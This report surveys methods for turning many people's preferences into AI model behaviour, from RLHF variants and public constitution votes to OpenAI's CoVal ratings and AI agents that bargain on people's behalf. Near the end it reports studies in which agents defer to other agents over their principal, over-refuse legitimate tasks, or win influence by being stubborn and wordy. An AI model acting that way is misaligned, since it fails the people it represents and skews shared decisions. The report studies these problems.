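The three raters like the first answer best and the third least, and the two raters have the opposite ranking. This is the same 3-to-2 split as in the house, so the best fit again puts a gap of 0.27 between neighbouring answers. The first two answers differ only by one point of detail, so a point of detail must be worth 0.27. The second and third differ by one point of detail and one point of politeness. Detail already accounts for the whole 0.27 gap between them, so politeness must be worth nothing.

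Adding a near-copy of every answer barely changes the fit. If the copy of the third answer is very slightly less detailed than the original, and more polite by a slightly larger amount, all five raters prefer the copy. The model still gives it a lower score, because the score depends only on detail.

In this example the two answers are almost identical, so the mistake does little harm. Unanimity is also rare among thousands of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned about developers who judge answers by a few written principles and treat each principle as a voter. A model could then favour an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. They prove that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can still make this mistake. Under suitable assumptions, a reward model with fixed weights respects unanimous preferences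 if developers choose comparisons in which the differences between answers are equally large and point evenly in all directions. These theorems don't establish how often real reward models make the mistake, so developers would still need to check.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in several ways. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved in 2025 that adding near-duplicates of one answer can substantially change the scores of other answers.

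We can see this in the house if the residents choose by Bradley–Terry and the dataset contains three versions of the lift plan that differ only in wording. The terrace wins 57% of its comparisons with the lift but only 45% with the stairlift plan, so the extra comparisons with the lift raise its average win rate to 54.0%. The stairlift plan's average falls to 53.7%. The terrace now gets the highest score, although no one's preferences have changed.

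Their remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, so the three versions of the lift would count for about as much as one. The developer has to choose how to measure closeness, and a poor measure could merge answers that differ in an important way. NLHF ignores exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect it. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives theoretical limits on lost utility that depend on the number of features people care about instead of the number of answers, so adding a duplicate doesn't make them worse.

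### Remedies that use only the comparisons

The sign estimator changes step 2 of RLHF. Standard training considers how confidently the scores predict each choice. *The Sign Estimator* proposes counting only how many choices the scores predict correctly, so that they follow the majority on each pair as far as possible. The paper proves that, with enough data, this method ranks answers by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that people's utilities are spread evenly on both sides of the average, whereas standard RLHF can get the ranking wrong even under this condition.

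The preferences in the house aren't symmetric, because the two lift supporters have much more at stake than the other three residents. The sign estimator would follow the majority and choose the terrace.

The paper tests the method on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from real Americans' survey answers. Their preferences didn't meet the symmetry condition. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 41° (0° is a perfect match), compared with 63° for standard RLHF. The share of answer pairs that the scores ranked wrongly fell from about 13% to under 8%. The test didn't include training a chatbot on these scores.

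Proportional methods give each answer a chance that roughly matches its support. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from each answer's worst result against any rival. If the lift wins only 40% of its comparisons with the terrace, at most 40% of people can like the lift best. This upper limit is 60% for the terrace and 40% for each of the other plans. Scaling the limits to add up to 100% gives the terrace a 43% chance and the others 29% each. The average total is 18, compared with 14 for the terrace alone. But the stairlift plan gets the same chance as the lift, because the comparisons can't show that nobody likes the stairlift best.

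Kim and colleagues prove that no method can be proportional and also always pick an option that beats every rival by majority. Their method has a setting that moves it towards the majority's choice. To measure proportionality, they divide the chance that the method picks each answer by the share of people who like that answer best. The lowest result is the score, and a score of 1 means perfect proportionality.

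In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a random film 78% of the time, compared with 77% for NLHF and 60% for the proportional method. The proportional method scored 0.49 on proportionality, while RLHF and NLHF both scored 0. The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, using simulated raters. On questions about favourite colours, the proportional method beat the starting model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO, and raised proportionality only from 0 to 0.09. On ordinary prompts where the raters liked different styles, the win rates were almost equal, at 84% and 85%, and proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50.

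A proportional chatbot gives different answers to the same question at random. This suits film suggestions but would be a poor way to decide whether to help with a dangerous request, because the people who wanted the request refused would get a refusal only some of the time.

### Remedies that need to know who is answering

Raters often aren't typical of the people who will use a model. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed a method for selecting citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 raters, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, such as age, education and religion. They trained one model on only the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's comparisons, weighted by each rater's chance of getting onto such a panel.

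GPT-5.2 judged which model's answers best followed 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. With Llama models of 8 billion parameters, the panel's model won 61.8% of the time against the model trained on all raters equally. The model trained with weights won only 52.0% of the time against that same model.

The difference between these two results is puzzling, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weights give the average training objective over all the panels they might have drawn. Better representation alone should therefore help both models about equally. They trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The panel's model also saw the same comparisons many more times, though it still came first when they shortened its training. This makes the 2-point gain the safer estimate of what representation achieves. The method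 also requires personal information about raters, and it doesn't measure intensity. A panel that perfectly represented the house would still have three terrace supporters for every two lift supporters.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors proposed in 2024, protects the worst-off group. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the chatbot to make the lowest group reward as high as possible. If the groups' rewards were on the residents' common scale, the method would select the stairlift plan.

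But comparisons show only differences between rewards, so each group's zero is arbitrary, and the developer can't tell which group is worst off without further assumptions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. Sorting people into groups is also difficult. In the sign estimator's test, sorting people into two groups and averaging the groups' rewards improved on standard RLHF, but three or five groups gave worse results than two. Protecting the lowest group also gives a tiny group as much power as a huge one.

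Developers can also keep several reward models instead of combining them into one. Halpern and co-authors developed a way to fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's, without first sorting people into groups. The chatbot could then show several answers, pick the one that best fits what a user has said, or choose among them at random. Personalisation methods estimate each user's own reward function. Fitting a separate model to each person would take too much data, so these methods typically describe each user as a mixture of a few shared reward functions and estimate the mixture from a handful of their choices.

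Personalisation works well for the length of a summary, because one user's long summary doesn't affect anyone else. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It also can't settle questions that need one shared answer, such as what the house should build or whether a chatbot should help people make weapons.

The table compares the remedies, assuming that the residents always choose the plan they prefer.

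| Method | What it needs besides anonymous comparisons | What it sacrifices | Choice in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF | Nothing | Minorities with strong preferences | Terrace |
| Sign estimator | Symmetric disagreement | Accuracy when a minority cares much more | Terrace |
| Proportional method | Nothing | Consistent answers and some majority support | Terrace 43%, the others 29% each |
| Representative panel | Raters' personal characteristics | Some raters' data or influence | Terrace |
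| MaxMin-RLHF | Several choices per person and comparable rewards | Total utility | Stairlift plan |
| Several reward models | Often several choices per person | A single answer | A different plan for each group |
| Personalisation | Choices from each user | Shared standards | A different plan for each resident |

None of the methods that produce a single model reliably picks the lift. A developer who wants strong preferences to count should therefore collect better data before looking for a better formula. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that even a second comparison from each person allows a partial correction to DPO. If every type of person gives feedback on every pair of answers, direct training can in theory find the best chatbot, but only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree. To use those pairs, the developer has to train a separate reward model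 for each type and average the results, which costs much more.

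## Collecting public input on how a model should behave

A developer can ask people what rules a chatbot should follow, rather than guess their wishes from the answers they prefer. Researchers use the term collective alignment for setting a model's behaviour through a process that draws on many people's views. Every such exercise contains an aggregation rule, even if its organisers call it a survey, because somebody has to turn thousands of responses into one set of rules or one score. Most of these aggregation rules give little weight to how strongly people feel.

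### Voting on a chatbot's constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked 1,002 US adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. In constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers using the constitution's written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and developers use its choices as training data.

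The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that this kind of training can't teach, such as reporting crimes.

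The software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.723 or more. A statement with equal support in both groups needs 85% in each to pass. One supported by everyone in group A and 70% of group B scores 0.70 and fails. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as the constitution Anthropic was already using for its Claude models.

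*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". That is a little harsh, since a bare majority is nowhere near enough. Multiplying the two shares also protects the smaller group, much as the Nash product protects someone who would gain almost nothing. A chart in the paper puts 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, so a vote in the smaller group moves the score almost twice as much. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants the text reports.)

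But the score protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group, not people who have an unusual need but otherwise vote like everyone else. A "pass" also counts against a statement, because only "agree" votes raise its score. If 5% of people badly need a rule and most of the others pass because they have never thought about it, the rule fails.

How strongly people agree does not affect the result. Suppose the house used this method, the software grouped the residents by whether they struggle with the stairs, and each resident agreed with any plan worth at least half as much to her as her favourite. The stairlift plan would score 1 × 1 = 1. The terrace and the lift would each score 0, because each would have no support in one of the groups. The residents next door, where the stairs are only a mild annoyance, would vote the same way, so the stairlift plan would win in both houses,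 even though it does not have the highest total in either.

The participants mostly agreed. On a typical statement, the larger side led by about 75 percentage points. But people can agree with two principles that sometimes conflict. Nearly everyone may want a chatbot to be both honest and kind, and their votes don't show which they would rather give up. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and acknowledge the need for much more human input.

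To find out what the public constitution changed, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the difference was particularly large for disability. People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful but judged the standard model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists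 think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, pilot studies with around 1,000 people had led to some changes by early 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise in August 2025 with about 1,000 people from 19 countries, a third of whom were in the United States.

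Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and explained the rankings, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

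The 80% figure may overstate agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, and it may lean towards popular answers regardless of the Spec. The figure also gives every disagreement equal weight. Someone who disagrees with the Spec one time in five adds the same amount to the average whether she objects to the chatbot's tone or to how it responds when she mentions suicide.

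OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to people's own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants in one conversation would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Strong feelings could therefore influence the proposed changes if a careful reader noticed them, but OpenAI describes no rule for how much they should count.

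OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, describes one change OpenAI adopted. The Spec would explicitly allow models to write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.

Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, but it declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase, a website about language models, notes that people may not fully consider safety in a brief ranking exercise.

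### CoVal's ratings from −10 to 10

Participants in OpenAI's survey also rated what a good answer should do, and OpenAI released these ratings in January 2026 as a dataset called CoVal. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal* how they collected the ratings and turned them into a score. Of the exercises described here, this one is the most direct attempt to measure intensity.

For each prompt, participants saw six criteria and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the answer should meet the criterion, a negative one meant it shouldn't, and the size of the number showed how much the person cared. People could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts, with an average of about 15 criteria and 17 participants for each. For the prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy,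 for example, people wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials, and didn't want any hint that poorer people are lazy.

To score an answer, the researchers add up a contribution from every criterion it meets:

contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

They then divide the total by the highest score any answer could get. The table compares this formula with simply adding up the ratings.

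| Ratings of one criterion | Mean | Fourth root of the number of raters | Contribution | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people, with an average of 6 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 96 |
| One person gives 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Eight people give 10 and eight give −10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 people give 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the fourth root, 16 times as many people count only twice as much. One person who writes a criterion and rates it 10 has almost as much influence (10) as 16 people whose ratings average 6 (12). If she writes two such criteria, she has more (20). This could help someone with a rare need that nobody else thought of, but it could equally help someone who exaggerates, because nobody else gets a chance to object.

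The last two rows get the same score, so a developer can tell a sharp split from indifference only by looking at the individual ratings, which OpenAI has published. When people are split, it might be best to let each user choose.

In the house, the residents could rate the criterion "recommend the lift instead of the terrace". If their ratings matched their stakes, three would give −3 and two would give 9. The mean would be 1.8 and the contribution about 2.7, which favours the lift. If everyone exaggerated, three would give −10 and two would give 10, and the contribution would be about −3.0, which favours the terrace. CoVal can therefore pick the lift based on how much each resident has at stake, but only if people use the scale honestly and in similar ways.

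The researchers call this full set CoVal-full. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict with each other and weights them equally, so the ratings affect which criteria it includes but not how much each one counts. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

### How well CoVal predicts people's choices

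Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Each person ranked three answers per prompt: the original favourite, a rewrite meant to meet more of the criteria, and a rewrite meant just to be clearer and more helpful.

CoVal scores correctly predicted which of two answers an individual preferred slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted the crowd's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. This gap isn't surprising, because people disagree. If 65% of people prefer one answer to another, even a score that always identifies the crowd's favourite will mispredict the other 35%.

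The results on the original answers were weaker, with CoVal-full putting 61% of pairs in the crowd's order and CoVal-core 58%. One would expect stronger results on these answers, because participants wrote their criteria after seeing them and their scores varied more widely. Hitzig and colleagues say the two tests are hard to compare because the answers differed so much, but the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 75%.

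The test also gives no evidence that measuring intensity improved the predictions. CoVal-core gives every criterion equal weight and did just as well on the new answers, at 76%. A better test would be to replace every positive rating with 1 and every negative one with −1, recalculate the scores, and see whether the predictions got worse.

### Writing a statement for the whole group

A group doesn't have to choose from a fixed list. A language model can read what people think and draft a compromise that none of them suggested. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does this for small groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

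1. Around five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose which drafts to show.
4. The group members rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
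5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group votes again.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote. In the house example, the method would choose the terrace, no matter how much the other two residents needed the lift.

An earlier version predicted how much each person would like a draft and combined these predictions using welfare formulas ranging from the utilitarian sum to maximin. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* raises the familiar objections that strength of preference may not be comparable between people and that people might exaggerate it. Rankings avoid the first problem and limit the second, but they don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another.

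The final vote gives no extra weight to a resident's greater need, but drafting can partly make up for this. If a resident writes that she can't reach the bathroom, the system might draft a plan to build the terrace this year and save for a lift next year. The terrace supporters could well vote for that, though she would still depend on their votes.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write a rival statement. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The other members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's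 view.

In separate tests, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. They liked the revised statements less when the researchers hid the criticisms from the system, so they didn't prefer the revised statement just because it came later.

The groups also became less divided, and support for the majority position grew. Yet the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*. Perhaps people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. If so, written criticism gives strong feelings some influence even though the voting rule does not account for them.

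### Writing several statements

Sometimes no single statement can represent everyone fairly, so *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) produces a short list of statements, each of which represents an equal share of the participants.

Suppose the method has to choose five statements for 100 people. It looks for a group of 20 people and a statement that make the lowest rating within the group as high as possible. It assigns the statement to those 20 people, sets them aside, and repeats the search with everybody else. GPT-4o drafts the statements and uses people's written answers to predict how they would rate each one from 0 to 6.

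If GPT-4o did this perfectly, the list would meet a condition called balanced justified representation. For example, if 20 people all rated their assigned statements below 5, there would be no other statement that they would all rate 5 or higher. The same would hold for any other rating.

Like maximin, the method uses the level of people's ratings but not the differences between them. If the residents wanted a single statement, the method would therefore pick the stairlift plan. If they wanted two, the method would assign the terrace to three residents and the lift to the other two. Those two statements would describe the disagreement accurately but wouldn't tell the residents which plan to build.

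Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, and it ordered 86.7% of pairs of ratings correctly. The researchers turned the views of 100 US residents into five statements, then showed them to another 100. They matched 20 of these people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person rated theirs below "well".

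A long list of opinions may not fit into one prompt, but Fish and colleagues prove that random samples of people are enough if their preferences aren't too complex. The samples don't have to grow with the population. A later paper with the same main title as theirs, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), cautions that GPT-4o's answers come without guarantees and can be biased, invented or sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The paper's method reduces the problem by considering many drafts each time.

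The next table applies these methods to the three building plans, assuming that the residents answer honestly, that their ratings share a scale, and that nobody drafts a fourth plan. It omits OpenAI's survey because OpenAI's staff chose the changes themselves instead of using a formula.

| Method | What people provide | What happens to intensity | Choice in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Agree, disagree or pass | Ignored | Stairlift plan |
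| CoVal | Ratings from −10 to 10 | Averaged | Lift |
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions and rankings | Ignored in the vote | Terrace |
| Generative social choice, one statement | Written opinions and ratings from 0 to 6 | Only levels count | Stairlift plan |
| Generative social choice, two statements | Written opinions and ratings from 0 to 6 | Only levels count | Terrace and lift |

### Who takes part

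A sample of 1,000 people is large enough to measure majority opinion fairly well, but it contains few of the people with the most at stake in any one rule. If 1% of users rely on a screen reader, the sample would include about 10 of them. With 17 participants per prompt, as in CoVal, about 84% of prompts would have no screen reader user among their participants.

The samples leave out other people too. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but a chatbot's behaviour may also affect the 42% who hadn't. Huang and colleagues recommend teaching people about AI first in communities that have little experience of it.

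An organiser could also recruit extra people from the groups that a rule affects most, or give their answers more weight. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that everyone affected should count as a stakeholder, and that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development. The paper proposes that a democratic body, such as a citizens' council with expert advisers, should set the weights so that developers can't use technical arguments to overrule the public. Somebody would still have to choose the council's members. But people may find it easier to agree that blind users should have more say about accessibility than to agree on every accessibility rule.

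### Who writes the options

Huang and colleagues started the Polis vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of which drew on ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They doubt these affected the result much, because participants added so many others and mainly the first voters would have seen the original 21. The researchers probably had more influence later, when they removed statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions. They limited that influence by having two or three people work independently and then resolve their disagreements.

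OpenAI had more control over the options because it chose the prompts and its models wrote the answers. Participants also judged each case in isolation, so someone could support erotica without considering how to keep it away from children. Letting people write their own criteria helps, but in CoVal no one else rated them. A second round in which other people rated those criteria would show whether each one mattered to one person or to many. OpenAI also didn't check its final proposals with participants, which it could do fairly cheaply.

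When an AI system writes the drafts, its mistakes can also give people unequal influence. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Users of the Habermas Machine rank the final drafts themselves, which catches some errors, but they can't vote for a draft the system never showed them. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should complement human deliberation and strengthen the relationships that deliberation depends on.

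### Who has the final say

OpenAI treats public input as advice. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from different departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with internal problems, new safety policies and new products.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version of the Spec organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users direct the model.

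A company has good reasons not to treat survey results as binding. Reviewers can consider dangers that don't show up in individual rankings, such as large-scale political manipulation. It would also be hard to explain why 1,000 people who happened to sign up should decide for everyone else. But a company that is free to choose which results to follow can adopt the changes it already wanted and call them public input.

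Public input also has the least influence over the rules that apply to all users, which is where people most need a shared decision. The Spec contains hard rules, which users can't change, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI says that the more authority a rule has, the less likely a public proposal to change it is to succeed. The public therefore has the most say over behaviour that users could often adjust for themselves.

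A company could give the public more power without handing over every decision. Before collecting votes, it could promise to adopt any proposal with, say, 85% support in every group unless the proposal broke a published safety limit, and to explain each refusal. That would do little for a small minority with a lot at stake, so the company could also promise to investigate any criterion that even a few people rate close to 10 or −10, and to ask the people it affects before deciding.

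## AI agents that speak for individual members

Public consultations reach few people, partly because taking part is a chore. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, only about 0.5 to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. People could instead each tell an AI agent what they want, and the agents would deliberate, vote or bargain on their behalf until the group reached a decision.

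Anthis and colleagues call such representatives pluralistic agents. An agent could join far more discussions than a person has time for, including technical ones that a person would need training to join. It could also take part in decisions that depend on private information, which companies and governments can't readily share with the public.

Agents could report intensity more fully than a ballot does. An agent can offer a resident a series of gambles to find out how close she thinks the stairlift plan comes to the lift. It chooses each gamble so that her answer halves the range of possible values, and five answers narrow that range to about 3% of the distance between her best and worst plans. But nobody will answer five questions about each of several hundred decisions a year, so the agent would have to guess most of her preferences. It might guess badly, or lose the argument to a more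 forceful agent.

### How pushy agents shift a budget

Anthis and colleagues first used a language model to simulate people based on invented life stories. An agent interviewed each one. Five agents then held a discussion, and a separate model, the Policy Writer, revised a draft after every round.

When 1,000 groups wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, every group agreed at the earliest possible point. In 90% of cases, a simulated person found the rule they most wanted in their own group's text. They also found it 69% of the time in the text of a group they hadn't belonged to. Much of the apparent success therefore came from people wanting similar things.

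The researchers therefore had agents divide a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for the others. These agents held the nearly 6,000 discussions in which longer messages brought more influence. A parallel experiment of the same size used only Google's Gemini models. On average, having an agent raised the share of the final budget that went where the simulated person wanted it by about 6.2 percentage points, from 68.8% in groups where that person had no agent to 75.0%.

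The table shows how much an agent's behaviour mattered in the Gemini experiment. In the first two rows, each extra word, or each step on a ten-point scale, is assumed to have the same effect.

| Difference between two agents | Gain for the person represented, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Told to write 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Told to be as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible | 3.1 |
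| States the person's preferred percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 |
| States exaggerated percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaks fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| Uses the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

If the first two effects add together, the gap between a wordy, stubborn agent and a brief, agreeable one is about as large as the whole benefit of having an agent. Long messages affected where the money went even though the researchers assigned message length at random, so length did not indicate higher stakes. Outside the experiment, people with more at stake may well have more to say, which would justify some extra influence.

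Exaggerating worked no better than giving honest numbers, and it worked worse in the main experiment, which used models from several companies. This result depends on how the Policy Writer handles extreme demands, and simply adding up the numbers would still reward exaggeration.

### What 746 people thought

Anthis and colleagues then ran a study with 746 US adults, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person helped to set three AI safety budgets, in random order:

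- by joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other people
- by giving an interview to an agent, which then spoke for them in such a discussion
- by giving an interview to a single model, which wrote the budget on its own.

Most people preferred to take part themselves. Their average ratings were 7.6 out of 10 for speaking directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining fairness gap could be due to chance.

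The 68% figure is the most favourable of the study's three measures of satisfaction, and corresponds to a questionnaire people filled in after each process. The same calculation gives 58% for the ratings people gave when comparing all three processes at the end, and 40% for the ratings they gave while a process was under way.

Direct participation also meant arguing with four AI agents, and at least one participant found it hard to keep up with them. The researchers asked whether people would rather send an agent or join a discussion with other humans, and the answers were evenly split. The study therefore can't establish how agents compare with an ordinary meeting.

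People generally thought their agents represented them accurately, and doubts about accuracy explained almost none of the preference for speaking directly. Some missed having control. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another that their agent had been "steamrolled".

People's preferred budgets also shifted, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. An agent that relies on an earlier interview may therefore keep arguing for something the person no longer wants.

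### Whether an agent knows what someone wants

The agents in that study had just interviewed people about the decision at hand. An agent that acts hundreds of times a year would have to infer most preferences from older information, and models are not yet good at this.

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested digital twins, which are models that answer questions as particular people would, based on data about them. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. An agent that speaks for one member must predict that person's views, which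 is harder than estimating an average. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) describes a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they modelled.

Models do no better when they know only someone's demographic group. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for disadvantaged people, such as those with low incomes or little education. On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, the models missed real differences between groups.

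That last mistake could change which plan the house chooses. Suppose the agents of the two residents who struggle with the stairs assume that these residents' preferences are closer to everyone else's than they really are. If the agents move the two residents' utilities 29% of the way towards those of the terrace supporters, the stairlift plan overtakes the lift for the highest total. Beyond 50%, the terrace wins. The opposite mistake would hurt the house next door, where an agent that stereotypes people with bad knees might report that they desperately need a lift when the stairs only annoy them.

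An older study had more favourable results. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) trained models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted a person's other choices better than a baseline which assumed that people always support their own candidate's proposals. That is a weak baseline, and predicting which policy someone would choose is easier than predicting how much they care about it.

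In Project Deal, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in a marketplace. After an interview of under ten minutes, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but a second snowboard was presumably worth much less to him than the first.

### Agents that give way

An agent may depart from its principal's wishes even when it has identified them correctly. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) studies agents that consult other agents before deciding for a user. The deciding agents often followed the others over their own reasoning, and a mistaken group could override an agent that had the right answer. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's views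 during a debate.

An agent also has to be careful about what it reveals. Admitting that a resident who needs the lift has nowhere else to live weakens her bargaining position, but if the agent refuses to discuss her circumstances at all, nobody will learn why she needs the lift.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 models on this kind of problem, in which an agent must stay loyal to one person while another pushes back. Some models refused far too often, while others were more selective. Adding instructions about loyalty lowered Claude Sonnet's rate of harmful responses to 19.4%, which is still high for a representative. Models that leaked less also refused more, and neither the instructions nor extra training removed this trade-off.

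### Stronger and weaker agents

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents, or from differences in their quality and number. Even if each person gets exactly one agent, the agents still vary in quality, and Project Deal is the best evidence of how those differences affect real people.

People with the stronger model got better prices and completed about two more deals each. The average price was $24.18 when a stronger model sold to a weaker one and $18.63 when both sides had the stronger model, though the items may have differed.

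People who did worse because they had the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Anthropic compared how 28 people ranked their results from two runs, one with the stronger model and one with the weaker. Seventeen preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred those with the weaker one, a split that could easily arise by chance. This is a reason to be wary of the satisfaction ratings in the study of 746 people, because people can be happy with an agent that serves them badly.

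Aggressive instructions had no significant effect in Project Deal, whereas uncooperative agents gained influence in the budget discussions. This may be because the budget experiments involved about 30,000 agents each, enough to reveal effects too small to detect among the 69 people in Project Deal. The settings also differ. A buyer who dislikes a pushy seller can go elsewhere, but the Policy Writer had to produce one budget for everybody, so it couldn't walk away from a stubborn agent.

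Bargainers can also reach equal results in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for the other colours. For example, if a blue chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 90 cents to another player, the owner gains 30 cents by trading it for the other player's green chip, and the other player gains 40.

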